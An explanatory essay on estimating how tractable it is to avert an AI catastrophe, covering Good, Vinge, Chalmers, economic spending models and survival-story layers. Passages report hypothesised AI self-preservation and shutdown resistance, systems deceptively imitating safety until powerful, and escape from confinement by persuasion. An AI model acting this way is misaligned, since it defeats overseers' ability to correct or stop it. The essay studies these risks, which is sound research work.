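# Can a Catastrophe from Badly Designed AI Be Averted? How Tractability Is Estimated

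## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

A technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines become good enough at designing machines that each generation builds a more capable successor, until they are far more intelligent than any human. Many writers call this an intelligence explosion. A negative singularity is one that is permanently disastrous for humanity, through extinction or a lasting loss of control over the future. Proposals for avoiding one include research into safer designs, laws, and agreements between companies or states. How well such efforts could work depends on the problem's tractability, meaning how much of it a given proportional increase in resources would solve. People who seem to disagree about tractability are often answering different questions.

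### From an explosion to a negative singularity

The statistician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that once people had built a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. He named two possible endings, Utopia and the extermination of the human race. He thought the outcome would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. This is a claim about tractability, because designers supply the aim.

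Good's better-known 1965 article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with a different worry, that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Its central argument is that because such a machine would far surpass any human in every intellectual activity, including designing machines, it could design better machines and would be the last invention people needed to make. Good added the proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

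The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the term "singularity" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" in the 1950s, but he seems to have meant ordinary technical progress. Vinge meant the creation of superhuman intelligence, and he thought human extinction was one possible result. He doubted that anyone could prevent the singularity, because a country that banned such machines would only leave them to a competitor. He also expected attempts at control to fail. A mind that thought far faster than its keepers would talk its way out of confinement, he argued, and built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, which competition would then favour. He hoped that people could make a less hostile outcome likelier through their choice of starting conditions,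 though he admitted that the right choice might not be clear. A catastrophe might therefore be averted either by preventing an intelligence explosion or by steering one, and Vinge held out some hope only for steering.

David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) divides the argument into premises that critics can challenge one at a time. It uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one that exceeds the most intelligent human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI; that if there is AI, there will soon be AI+; and that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. Each holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a deliberate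 decision to stop. Chalmers thought disinclination and active prevention were the most likely defeaters, but did not think it obvious that there would be any. AI++ is a higher bar than what most of the literature calls superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

The argument depends on the ratio between a system's ability and that of the system that built it. Suppose a system of ability *G* can build one of ability *δG*, where *δ* is greater than 1 and does not shrink from one generation to the next. After *n* generations, ability is *δⁿG*. At 10% a generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations, which might pass quickly if the designers are fast machines. But if a 10% gain leads to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, ability levels off a little over 20% above where it began. Chalmers regarded such diminishing returns as perhaps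 the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

Self-sustaining acceleration had probably not begun by September 2026, according to the best available estimate. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model AI progress as a network of feedback loops. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% change in another. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. In the simplest case, each improvement leads to a larger one if the product is above one, while the gains fade if it is below one, as in Chalmers's halving series, where it is one half. Their calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening. They describe the calculation as back-of-the-envelope,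 and it is too rough to show when the loops will become strong enough. They also consider the possibility that AI systems will improve at AI research benchmarks without improving at broader, economically valuable work, which would be a much smaller event than the explosion Good described.

The idea that the outcome depends on design took hold around the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 and which is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, the institute at first meant to build safe advanced AI itself and only later turned to the dangers of AI built by others. In those years enthusiasts often used "Singularity" to mean a good outcome. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky described the design features that a benevolent AI would need, which made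 benevolence an engineering problem that people could solve or fail to solve. By 2010 the institute's writers were speaking of a "positive Singularity", which implied that a Singularity could also be negative. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, refused to predict whether the intelligence explosion would go well or badly, arguing that intervening would be pointless if the outcome were predetermined.

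*So You Want to Save the World*, a 2011 blog post, repeats a summary by Daniel Dewey. It says that human values are complex, so an AI is unlikely to share them unless somebody makes the considerable effort to engineer them in, and a bad intelligence explosion is therefore the default. But goal-preserving self-improvement seems possible, so a good explosion is "likely possible" too. The post also urges most readers to donate to an organisation such as the Singularity Institute, which is a reason to check its optimism against other sources. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), both at the institute, were more guarded. They recommended ways to raise the odds of a controlled explosion relative to an uncontrolled one, which could still leave the uncontrolled one far more likely.

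The futurist David Wood (2025) still uses this vocabulary in *An audacious singularity analogy*, where he warns of a "negative technological singularity". He hopes that developers will switch to AI that is transparent and has no autonomy once they see that it can deliver the same benefits. He concedes that neither transparency nor the lack of autonomy is a complete answer.

### How a bad design could bring one about

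In a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. Competent engineers could make that mistake, and "bad design" in this literature seldom means sloppy programming.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. It arises when developers give the system a goal, or train it towards one, that differs from what they meant. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's illustration, a superintelligent system told to maximise paperclip production converts the Earth into a factory. Burden and colleagues explain that asking for one million paperclips and then a safe shutdown would also fail, because the system can never be quite certain of its count and so has a reason to spend ever more resources on counting again. Reasonable-sounding goals can also be dangerous.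 Chalmers imagines a system that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, and he does not expect humans to survive it in the long run.

While the system is weak, the mismatch is a nuisance, because someone notices the odd behaviour and changes the code. Once the system improves itself or its developers build a stronger version, it can pursue the same goal with far greater means. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that some behaviours help with almost any goal, among them acquiring resources, staying in operation and keeping the goal unchanged. People need scarce resources to live, and Yudkowsky and colleagues think the danger is that a system would take them out of indifference rather than malice. They add that an unsafe system might imitate a safe one until it was powerful, since its developers would otherwise destroy it. If so, good behaviour in early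 tests is weak evidence about later behaviour.

An error becomes a catastrophe when people lose every means of correcting it. Researchers call a system corrigible if its overseers can readily stop or change it, but corrigibility is hard to specify. Nate Soares and colleagues examined a system with a shutdown button. If the system assigns too low a value to shutdown, it has a reason to keep people from pressing the button, and if the value is too high, it has a reason to make them press it. According to Burden and colleagues, a value that leaves the system indifferent rewards large gambles that end in a forced shutdown whenever they fail.

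Every step in this reasoning has critics. Much of it treats an advanced AI as a maximiser of expected utility, an agent that scores outcomes and picks the action with the best average score. Burden and colleagues point out that humans are generally intelligent without obviously working that way. The reasoning also depends on an old philosophical dispute. If Kant was right that a fully rational being is a moral one, a sufficiently intelligent machine might discard a bad goal without anyone's help, whereas on Hume's view any degree of intelligence can serve any goal. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain. On the Kantian view, some of the risk would vanish whatever the designers did, so they would deserve no credit for that reduction.

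### Four questions that people run together

"How worried should we be?" combines at least four questions: how large the risk is, whether anyone can avert the catastrophe, whether people will avert it, and how far additional work changes the odds.

In this invented example, a reader named Ines puts the chance of a negative singularity at 20% if all safety work stopped today, which she considers an appallingly large risk. She thinks the problem is largely soluble, because unlimited money, talent and political will would reduce the risk to 5%. But companies are racing and governments are slow, so she expects only another $2 billion of safety work, which would bring the risk to 16%. If a donor added $100 million to that, she thinks the risk would fall to 15.9%, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. These four beliefs are consistent, but someone who heard only one of them could mistake Ines for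 an alarmist or an optimist.

Real authors hold similar combinations of views. The policy document *The Problem* calls building a superintelligence with the wrong goals lethally dangerous, but also maintains that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. Chalmers proposed several constraints on AI design that might improve the outcome. He said it was far from clear that anyone would be in a position to impose them, because competitive pressure pushes developers to ignore them, and he largely set aside the question of what people would do.

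The terms that keep these questions apart all have a value in Ines's case.

| Term | Meaning | Ines's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | The probability of catastrophe if people do a stated amount of safety work and no more | 20% with no further work; 16% with the expected $2 billion |
| Removable share | The fraction of the baseline risk that unlimited effort could eliminate | 15 of 20 points, or 75% |
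| Absolute reduction | The fall in risk in percentage points | 4 points from the expected $2 billion |
| Relative reduction | The same fall as a fraction of the starting risk | One fifth |
| Marginal effect | The change in risk from one more unit of effort | 0.1 points for the next $100 million |
| Tractability | How much of the problem a given proportional increase in resources solves | Doubling $2 billion to $4 billion would cut 16% to 14.5%, about 9% of what remains |
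| Counterfactual | What would have happened without the effort under assessment | For the $2 billion as a whole, the world with a 20% risk |

Absolute and relative reductions are easy to confuse, which can make a project look more effective than it is. A fall from 10% to 9% and a fall from 1% to 0.9% are both relative reductions of a tenth, but the first is an absolute reduction of one percentage point and the second is only 0.1. The average effect of spending can also differ from the effect of spending more. In Ines's estimate, the $2 billion she expects to be spent removes four percentage points, an average of 0.2 for each $100 million, but the next $100 million removes only 0.1. A donor who used the average would expect twice the effect that Ines does. The marginal effect can also exceed the average, for instance if a field achieves little until it reaches a certain size.

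The counterfactual is the hardest of these quantities to observe. If a researcher finds a flaw in a training method in March that another team would have found in June, she has given three months of earlier warning. That may be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on what developers do with the method in those months. The counterfactual also matters for a decision not to build AI, which would remove one danger but might leave others that AI could have reduced. I. J. Good feared for human survival without ultraintelligent machines, and Yudkowsky and colleagues listed the long-term avoidance of nuclear risks among the things a well-designed AI might help with.

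### What a risk figure takes for granted

Baseline risk needs the most care, because people often give a risk estimate without saying how much safety work they assume. *The Problem* quotes two estimates by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI. The first is a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within twenty years, which he called a reasonable number to give governments. The second, from a question session in April 2024, is a risk of "more than 50%". He doesn't state his assumption about safety work in either quotation. The 10% might describe a world that makes a serious effort, in which case the risk without that effort would be much higher. Or it might describe a world that carries on as before, in which case further work could lower the risk.

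A similar gap appears when someone asks for the probability of extinction given badly designed AI, because the condition assumes that design has already failed. A respondent can answer 90% and still think the overall risk is small if they expect developers to design AI carefully. The answer also gives no information about what careful design would require or whether it would be enough. Estimating the overall risk also requires the probability that a badly designed system gets built, which is one of the things safety work is supposed to change.

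The omission can also mislead the people who decide how much work gets done. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 5% because he expects governments and companies to spend heavily on prevention. A minister reads the 5%, concludes that the problem is minor, and cuts the budget. The forecast depended on the spending she has just cut, so it no longer applies. If he had given her two numbers, one with the spending and one without it, she could have seen how much he thought the cut would raise the risk.

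## Why the chance of success counts as much as the size of the risk

A minister has no reason to fund prevention if the risk of an AI catastrophe stays at 20% whatever she spends, but prevention might be one of the best uses of her budget if the risk is 2% and a modest programme would halve it. Philanthropists and economists have expressed this comparison in formulas that multiply the size of the risk by the chance of success.

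### Three factors that multiply

Effective altruists, who look for the most cost-effective ways of doing good, often compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, gives each factor a unit:

- Importance = benefit gained ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
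- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

Multiplying the three cancels both percentages and leaves the benefit per extra dollar.

The calculation works for Ines, the invented reader who expects $2 billion of safety work to bring the risk down to 16%. If she treats those 16 points as the problem, solving 1% of it is worth 0.16 points. She expects another $100 million, a 5% increase in resources, to remove 0.1 points, or 0.625% of the problem, so each 1% increase solves 0.125% of it. An extra $1 million increases resources by 0.05%. Multiplying 0.16 × 0.125 × 0.05 gives 0.001 points per $1 million, which matches her original estimate of 0.1 points per $100 million. Halving her tractability figure (0.125) would halve the result, just as halving the importance (0.16) would.

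Ines could also have defined the problem as only the 11 points that she thinks unlimited effort could still remove. Importance would then fall to 0.11 and tractability would rise to about 0.18, but their product would stay the same. A commenter on Kwa's post concluded that people should be careful about comparing tractability across problems, since the figure depends on how someone defines each problem.

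### How far tractability can vary

Kwa argues that tractability varies less than people suppose. If cause A is 300 times larger than cause B, he thinks it is a very strong claim that A might also be 100 times less tractable. His benchmark is a problem that people have a 10% chance of solving if they double the resources. For a problem ten times less tractable, they would need about ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, to get the same 10% chance. He thinks most solvable problems are easier than that. A single doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times more tractable than the benchmark, and such problems are rare. Most problems worth analysing therefore fall within a hundredfold range, whereas the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had allowed for a ten-thousandfold range.

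Kwa assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of resources solves a similar share of the problem. Another commenter called this an "ignorance prior", a starting assumption for someone who knows nothing about the problem's structure. Knowing more about a problem can show that the assumption is wrong, as with Covid-19 vaccines. Going from $1 million to $2 million would have made almost no difference, because neither sum could pay for distributing doses to billions of people, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have mattered a great deal.

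Kwa names other exceptions. The cost of hauling rubbish out of a yard is roughly proportional to the amount of rubbish, so doublings are the wrong measure. Teleportation may be physically impossible, and even if it isn't, nobody knows where to begin. AI safety might be a similar exception. One reply to the post cites Rob Bensinger's summary of the view at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute: "we don't see a promising angle of attack on the core problem". Anyone who accepts that view can't rely on Kwa's range.

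Milder doubts lower the estimate less. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that AI safety has no solution should halve its expected tractability, and would have to be 99% sure to cut it a hundredfold. But a hundredfold range is still wide compared with the usual disagreements about the size of the risk. People who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and at 50% differ by a factor of 50, so even if Kwa is right, their views on tractability could matter more to a funding decision than their views on the danger.

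### A spending model with the chance of success inside it

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, separates the size of the risk from two different aspects of tractability. In his model, the probability of extinction depends on spending as follows:

risk(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ · e^(−αNx)

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
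| δ₀ | Risk if nobody spends anything on reducing it | 1% |
| φ | Removable share of δ₀ | 0.5 |
| ξ | Fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate | 0.5 |
| T | Years until the danger arrives | 10 |
| x | Spending per person, as a share of income over those years | The model solves for it |
| N | Number of people, in units that make today's population 1 | 1 |
| α | Effectiveness of total spending, which follows from ξ and T | αN = −T · ln(1 − ξ), about 6.9 |

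With no spending, the exponential term equals 1 and the risk is δ₀. As spending grows, that term shrinks towards zero and the risk falls towards (1 − φ)δ₀, which is 0.5% at the baseline. According to Jones's slides from August 2025, spending a whole year's GDP would lower the baseline risk from 1% to 0.75%.

A representative person in the model gives up some consumption now for a better chance of living out the rest of her life. Jones values that life at $10 million, a standard figure in US safety regulation, and in the baseline he gives no weight to future generations. She should keep spending on reducing the risk until the next dollar would do her as much good if she consumed it. The benefit of that dollar depends on how fast the risk falls as spending rises, which is αN · φδ₀ · e^(−αNx). The irremovable part, (1 − φ)δ₀, does not appear because spending doesn't change it. The size of the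 risk, δ₀, and the removable share, φ, therefore affect the best level of spending only through their product.

At the baseline, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk, δ₀, is 0.5% instead of 1%, recommended spending falls to 8.3%. If δ₀ stays at 1% but φ, the share of the risk that spending can remove, is halved to 0.25, the result must also be 8.3%, because in both cases spending can remove at most a quarter of a percentage point. Society should set the same budget in both cases, but the remaining risk would be 0.39% in the first and 0.89% in the second, where most of the risk cannot be removed.

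Under some conditions the best budget is zero. Jones first works out society's willingness to pay to remove the removable risk. A 40-year-old with $10 million worth of life ahead will have about $7.5 million worth left when the danger arrives in ten years. After discounting, that is about 120 times a year's consumption. Multiplying by the 1% risk and the removable half gives 0.6, or 60% of a year's GDP. Spending should then be zero if

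ξ × T × willingness to pay < 1

At the baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so under the model, spending is worthwhile. If φ or ξ were one-fifth as large, the left side would be about 0.6 and the best choice would be to spend nothing, even though the chance of extinction would still be 1%.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from ranges he chose: 0 to 2% for the risk, 0 to 1 for the removable share, 0 to 0.99 for ξ, and similarly broad ranges for the value of life and the time available. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs. That percentage depends on the ranges, so it isn't the probability that safety work is futile. When Jones let the risk go as high as 10%, it fell to 12.8%.

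The removable share and the effectiveness of spending are both part of what people mean by tractability, but they have different effects on the budget. A larger removable share always calls for more spending. With effectiveness, the best budget first rises and then falls:

| One year's GDP eliminates | Best annual spending | Share of removable risk eliminated | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% of GDP | 15% | 0.93% |
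| 50% | 15.8% | 67% | 0.67% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 87% | 0.57% |

If safety spending achieves little, most of the money is better kept for consumption, but if it achieves a great deal, a smaller sum is enough to get most of the benefit. A low budget can therefore reflect either pessimism or optimism about safety work.

The levels of these percentages are hard to reconcile with Jones's valuation of life. A year's GDP is about $85,000 a person. At the baseline, spending that much lowers the risk of death by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million a life. Even the first dollars spent, which do the most good, would return only about 40 cents each. The discrepancy appears to arise because the model counts the effect of ten years of spending but compares the value of life with only one year's sacrifice. Counting both over ten years would lower the left side of the test from 3 to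 about 0.3. Optimal spending at the baseline would then be zero, as it would in far more than a third of the simulations.

Spending would become worthwhile again if the risk were higher. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If δ₀ were 5%, spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk by 1.25 percentage points, which is worth $125,000 a person. The correction doesn't change how δ₀ and φ enter the model, so the comparison between them stands, but the case for large budgets now depends much more on their product being large.

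Later accounts repeat the original conclusions. In the abstract of his published chapter, in a 2025 book on the economics of transformative AI, Jones writes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. Dave Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports an average slightly above 8% and zero spending in about a third of the simulations.

Jones's baseline of 0.5 for ξ is an assumption, and nobody has measured the true value. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes, either. He studies a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year. His numbers come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In this scenario, safety research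 has to make the final model 57 times less dangerous within 30 months. At the productivity Gan assumes, that takes at least 17.2 months even if the developer devotes all its computing power to safety. If the true productivity is less than 57% of what he assumes, the regulator cannot keep both promises, however the developer divides its computing power. A moderate overestimate of tractability could therefore make the plan impossible even if the danger itself were estimated correctly.

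### The price of a certain cure

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach far larger sums than Jones because they estimate the value of eliminating the risk completely. They calculate how much consumption people could give up in a world where AI that can do all economically valuable work is certainly safe, and still be as well off as in a world where it might destroy humanity. If the risky world has a 10% chance of immediate extinction, people could give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever. This assumes logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, along with a 3% discount rate and 30% annual growth. With a 1% chance of immediate disaster and a 1% chance of a delayed one, people would still give up at least 10%.

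Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is spending far too little on AI safety. They may be right, but their calculation can't establish this without an estimate of what the money would achieve. A patient might give up most of her savings for a certain cure for a fatal illness, but that doesn't show what an untested drug is worth. Jones includes such an estimate. At his baseline, removing the entire risk is worth 1.2 years of GDP, but only half the risk can be removed, and he then allows for the limited effectiveness of spending.

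The payment calculation also assumes that nobody can halt AI development. Growiec and Prettner then consider a benevolent planner who can refuse to build the technology and has a more realistic aversion to risk. This planner goes ahead only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. Refusal would remove the whole risk without any progress in safety research, but its tractability depends on whether governments and companies could stop development, which the calculation leaves out.

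### Why the largest risks may be harder to reduce

In Jones's formula, doubling the risk δ₀ also doubles the number of percentage points that a given budget removes. That is plausible for risks of 1% or 2%, but much less so as the risk approaches certainty, because the arguments for a very high risk are often arguments that safety measures will fail. For example, Vinge's claim that a fast enough mind would talk its way out of confinement suggests both that AI is more dangerous and that confinement is less useful.

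A simple model can link effort to risk. Suppose that catastrophe follows if making AI safe is harder than people's efforts can manage, and that nobody knows how hard it is. If a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, describes that uncertainty, each extra unit of effort lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by the same amount. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Lowering the log-odds by 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 0.61. If the risk starts at 50%, the odds fall from 1 to about 0.61, and the risk falls to 37.8%.

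| Starting risk | Risk after the same improvement | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.61% | 0.39 points | 39% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 3.7 points | 37% |
| 50% | 37.8% | 12.2 points | 24% |
| 90% | 84.5% | 5.5 points | 6% |
| 99% | 98.36% | 0.64 points | 0.6% |

If the risk of catastrophe is 50%, many of the plausible levels of difficulty are just beyond what people can currently manage, so a little more effort has a good chance of being decisive. At 99%, nearly all of them are far out of reach, and at 1%, existing efforts are already enough in nearly every case. Someone almost certain of doom and someone almost certain of safety should therefore expect similar absolute reductions in risk from the same work, while someone in the middle should expect a reduction at least 19 times larger. For small risks, the relative reduction is nearly constant, so Jones's formula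 is a fair approximation over the 0 to 2% range he mainly uses.

The link between danger and difficulty also distorts estimates that multiply average importance by average tractability. Suppose an analyst gives equal odds to two scenarios. In the first, the risk is 90% and a safety programme would remove 1% of it, or 0.9 percentage points. In the second, the risk is 2% and the programme would remove 50% of it, or 1 point. The programme's expected benefit is therefore 0.95 points. But if the analyst multiplies the average risk, 46%, by the average relative reduction, 25.5%, she gets 11.7 points, about twelve times too much, because she has combined the high risk of the first scenario with the high tractability of the second.

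Experts' judgments offer a limited check on how reductions vary with the size of a risk. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged how likely various AI risks were to become catastrophic, first if current practice continued and then if organisations and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. Their estimate fell from 17% to 9% for misalignment and from 22% to 12% for dangerous capabilities. Risks that started higher tended to fall by more percentage points. The study suggests that experts may think those risks more tractable, that mitigation may already be under way, or that a larger number may have more room to fall. The reductions for misalignment and dangerous capabilities are both about 0.7 in log-odds, which fits the model above, but they also fit a simpler rule that pragmatic efforts remove a little under half of any risk. The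 model and the rule would differ clearly only for starting risks much higher than these.

### When the danger comes back

Jones treats extinction from AI as a danger people face once. If a similar danger returns every century, surviving the present one is worth less, because another catastrophe may soon follow. Toby Ord, Thomas Adamczewski and David Thorstad developed this argument in a model, which Arvo Muñoz Morán restates and extends in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*. In the simplest version, every century humanity survives has the same value *v*, every century carries the same extinction risk *r*, and safety work lowers the risk only in the current century.

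The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + …, which adds up to *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. That is four centuries' worth of value at a risk of 20% a century, and 99 at 1%. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point adds one hundredth of the value of surviving the century, or 0.01 × *v*/*r*. That gain is a twentieth of a century's value if the risk is 20%, and a full century's value, twenty times as much, if it is 1%.

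The model measures risk reductions in relative terms, which allows for a pessimist's possible objection that larger risks are easier to cut by a whole percentage point. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth removes two percentage points and cutting a 1% risk by a tenth removes 0.1, but each cut is worth exactly a tenth of a century. A higher estimate of the risk therefore doesn't change the value of a given relative reduction, and it lowers the value of a given absolute reduction.

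A continuing threat might also make people less willing to act. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, treat extinction risk as a source of impatience. People can partly or fully offset their own mortality by having children who outlive them, but extinction would kill the children too. In their model, a greater threat of extinction makes people give less weight to the future, which reduces their incentive to invest in preventing extinction. They suggest that this helps explain why societies spend so little on reducing catastrophic risks in general.

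The usual reply to the persistent-risk argument is that the danger may be concentrated in a short "time of perils", after which humanity would be much safer. In one of Muñoz Morán's examples, the world lasts at most 10,000 years, and the extinction risk is 0.2229% a year for the next century, or about one in five over the whole century, before falling to 0.01% a year. Halving the risk for the next five years adds about 29 years to humanity's expected future. If the risk stayed at 0.2229% a year throughout, the same reduction would add about two and a half years.

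Whether AI fits that pattern depends on what happens after a successful transition. A well-designed superintelligence might reduce other dangers, as Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped it would for nuclear war. But Growiec and Prettner include cases in which an AI system starts with good goals but later drifts from them, or in which its goals stop fitting a changed world and people can no longer correct it. The danger would then outlast the transition. Anyone who justifies safety work by the enormous value of the distant future needs some reason to think that later risks will be low. Jones's argument needs a much weaker assumption about later risks, because it rests on people already alive, and the 40-year-old in his model has only about 30 years left to live when the danger arrives.

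## Whether any route to a safe outcome exists

Jones assumes as a baseline that half of the risk is removable, but if no route to a safe outcome exists, the removable share is zero. If several routes exist, the share depends on how far effort can strengthen each one and on whether they would all fail for the same reason.

### Four survival stories

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, begins with an argument for doom that has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and each could be false in two ways, which gives four "survival stories". AI might never become extremely powerful because the science is too hard (a technical plateau) or because humanity forbids it (a cultural plateau). If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might give it no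 reason to destroy humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy humanity (oversight). The paper counts near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction, and it looks ahead a few thousand years. Both choices make every story harder to believe.

The case for a technical plateau is that intelligence may not be a single quantity that can keep growing, that larger language models may never plan well, and that developers may run out of human writing to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI systems could speed up AI research themselves. They also doubt that a catastrophe requires superintelligence, since millions of human-level systems in charge of much of the economy and its weapons might be dangerous enough. And an obstacle that lasts only decades does little to reduce the risk over millennia. Safety workers can do almost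 nothing to make a plateau more likely, because nobody can make the science harder. The prospect of a plateau therefore lowers the baseline risk without increasing the share of it that safety work can remove.

The main obstacle to a cultural plateau is competition. Vinge's argument that competition defeats prohibition has four steps:

1. Every advance in automation gives its owner an economic or military advantage.
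2. Some government or company will therefore pursue the next advance, even if it fears where the advances are leading.
3. A prohibition binds only those who obey it.
4. So a prohibition hands the lead to whoever ignores it, and the machines arrive anyway.

Cappelen and colleagues add that a developer keeps the gains from its own AI while everyone shares the risk. If two rival countries each run a programme with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 19%. A country that stops alone falls behind and still faces a 10% risk from its rival, and the risk drops to zero only if both stop.

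Step 3 is the easiest to challenge, because a ban that inspectors can enforce doesn't depend on willing obedience. The chips used to train large models are scarce and very hard to make, so governments might be able to track them. Step 1 also weakens if leaders come to believe that a catastrophe would wipe out their advantage. Cappelen and colleagues think public debate, persuasion by AI systems or a serious accident might change enough minds. The accident would have to be clearly the fault of an AI system, and not something developers could dismiss as a fixable bug. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars kill over a million people a year and remain legal. No accident has held back a technology for a thousand years. Chip monitoring and plans for turning an accident into a ban would help, though on this view preventing small accidents also removes chances to change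 minds.

In the alignment story, an AI system can be safe enough without admirable goals, for example if it cares only about pure mathematics and uses few resources. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such indifference would last. Companies want AI workers that help them beat competitors, so developers will train systems to take sides in human conflicts. Even a system with harmless goals might compete with people for resources or resist their control, as Omohundro's argument implies. If an indifferent system left Earth, its developers would go back to building one they could use. Cappelen and colleagues also have little confidence in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer. Better training methods would strengthen the alignment story. They suggest that it might also help to treat AI systems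 as partners with rights, or to expand into space so that humans and machines have less to fight over.

Oversight is meant to prevent catastrophe if powerful systems do have dangerous goals. People would have to detect any system that was planning humanity's destruction, perhaps with a lie detector that reads its internal states, and then shut it down in time. Each safeguard depends on something fallible, such as an operator or a switch, and small risks accumulate. A 0.1% chance of destruction each year becomes a 63% chance over a thousand years. To keep the risk over that period below 5%, the annual risk would have to be about one in 20,000.

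The total risk levels off if safety improves fast enough. If the annual risk began at 1% and halved every year, the total would never reach 2%. AI systems might help by designing better safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues expect safety to keep pace with capabilities less steadily, because new capabilities may appear before anyone has learned to contain them, and developers who find that their systems are safe go on to build stronger ones.

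Better tools for detection and shutdown would strengthen oversight if developers used them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether the standard arguments about shutdown support fears of an existential catastrophe. It also finds that some proposed solutions carry a high "safety tax" (what developers must give up, often in performance, to make a system safe).

### The chance that every story fails

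Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese that let an accident through only where their holes line up. They start with the chance that there is no technical plateau. They multiply it by the chance that humanity also fails to ban powerful AI, then by the chance that alignment fails given both of those failures, and finally by the chance that oversight fails given the other three. If each layer has a 50% chance of holding when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. They work through several imaginary forecasters:

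| Forecaster | Technical plateau holds | Cultural plateau holds | Alignment holds | Oversight holds | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

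Disagreements about individual layers compound. The strong optimist thinks each layer is nine times more likely to hold than the pessimist does, and the pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. (Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply that factor to the chances of survival, which differ only about threefold.) A forecaster who gives every layer between a 5% and a 25% chance of holding should put the risk of destruction between 32% and 81%.

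Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance would need to be more than 75% confident in alignment or oversight to get below that figure, which they think is a lot of confidence. But nobody has measured any of these probabilities, and the arithmetic can't show that 75% is too high, so their conclusion depends on how convincing the obstacles are.

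### Safeguards that fail together

The benefit of several layers of safeguards depends on whether they fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail in one case in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail together, the risk stays at 10%.

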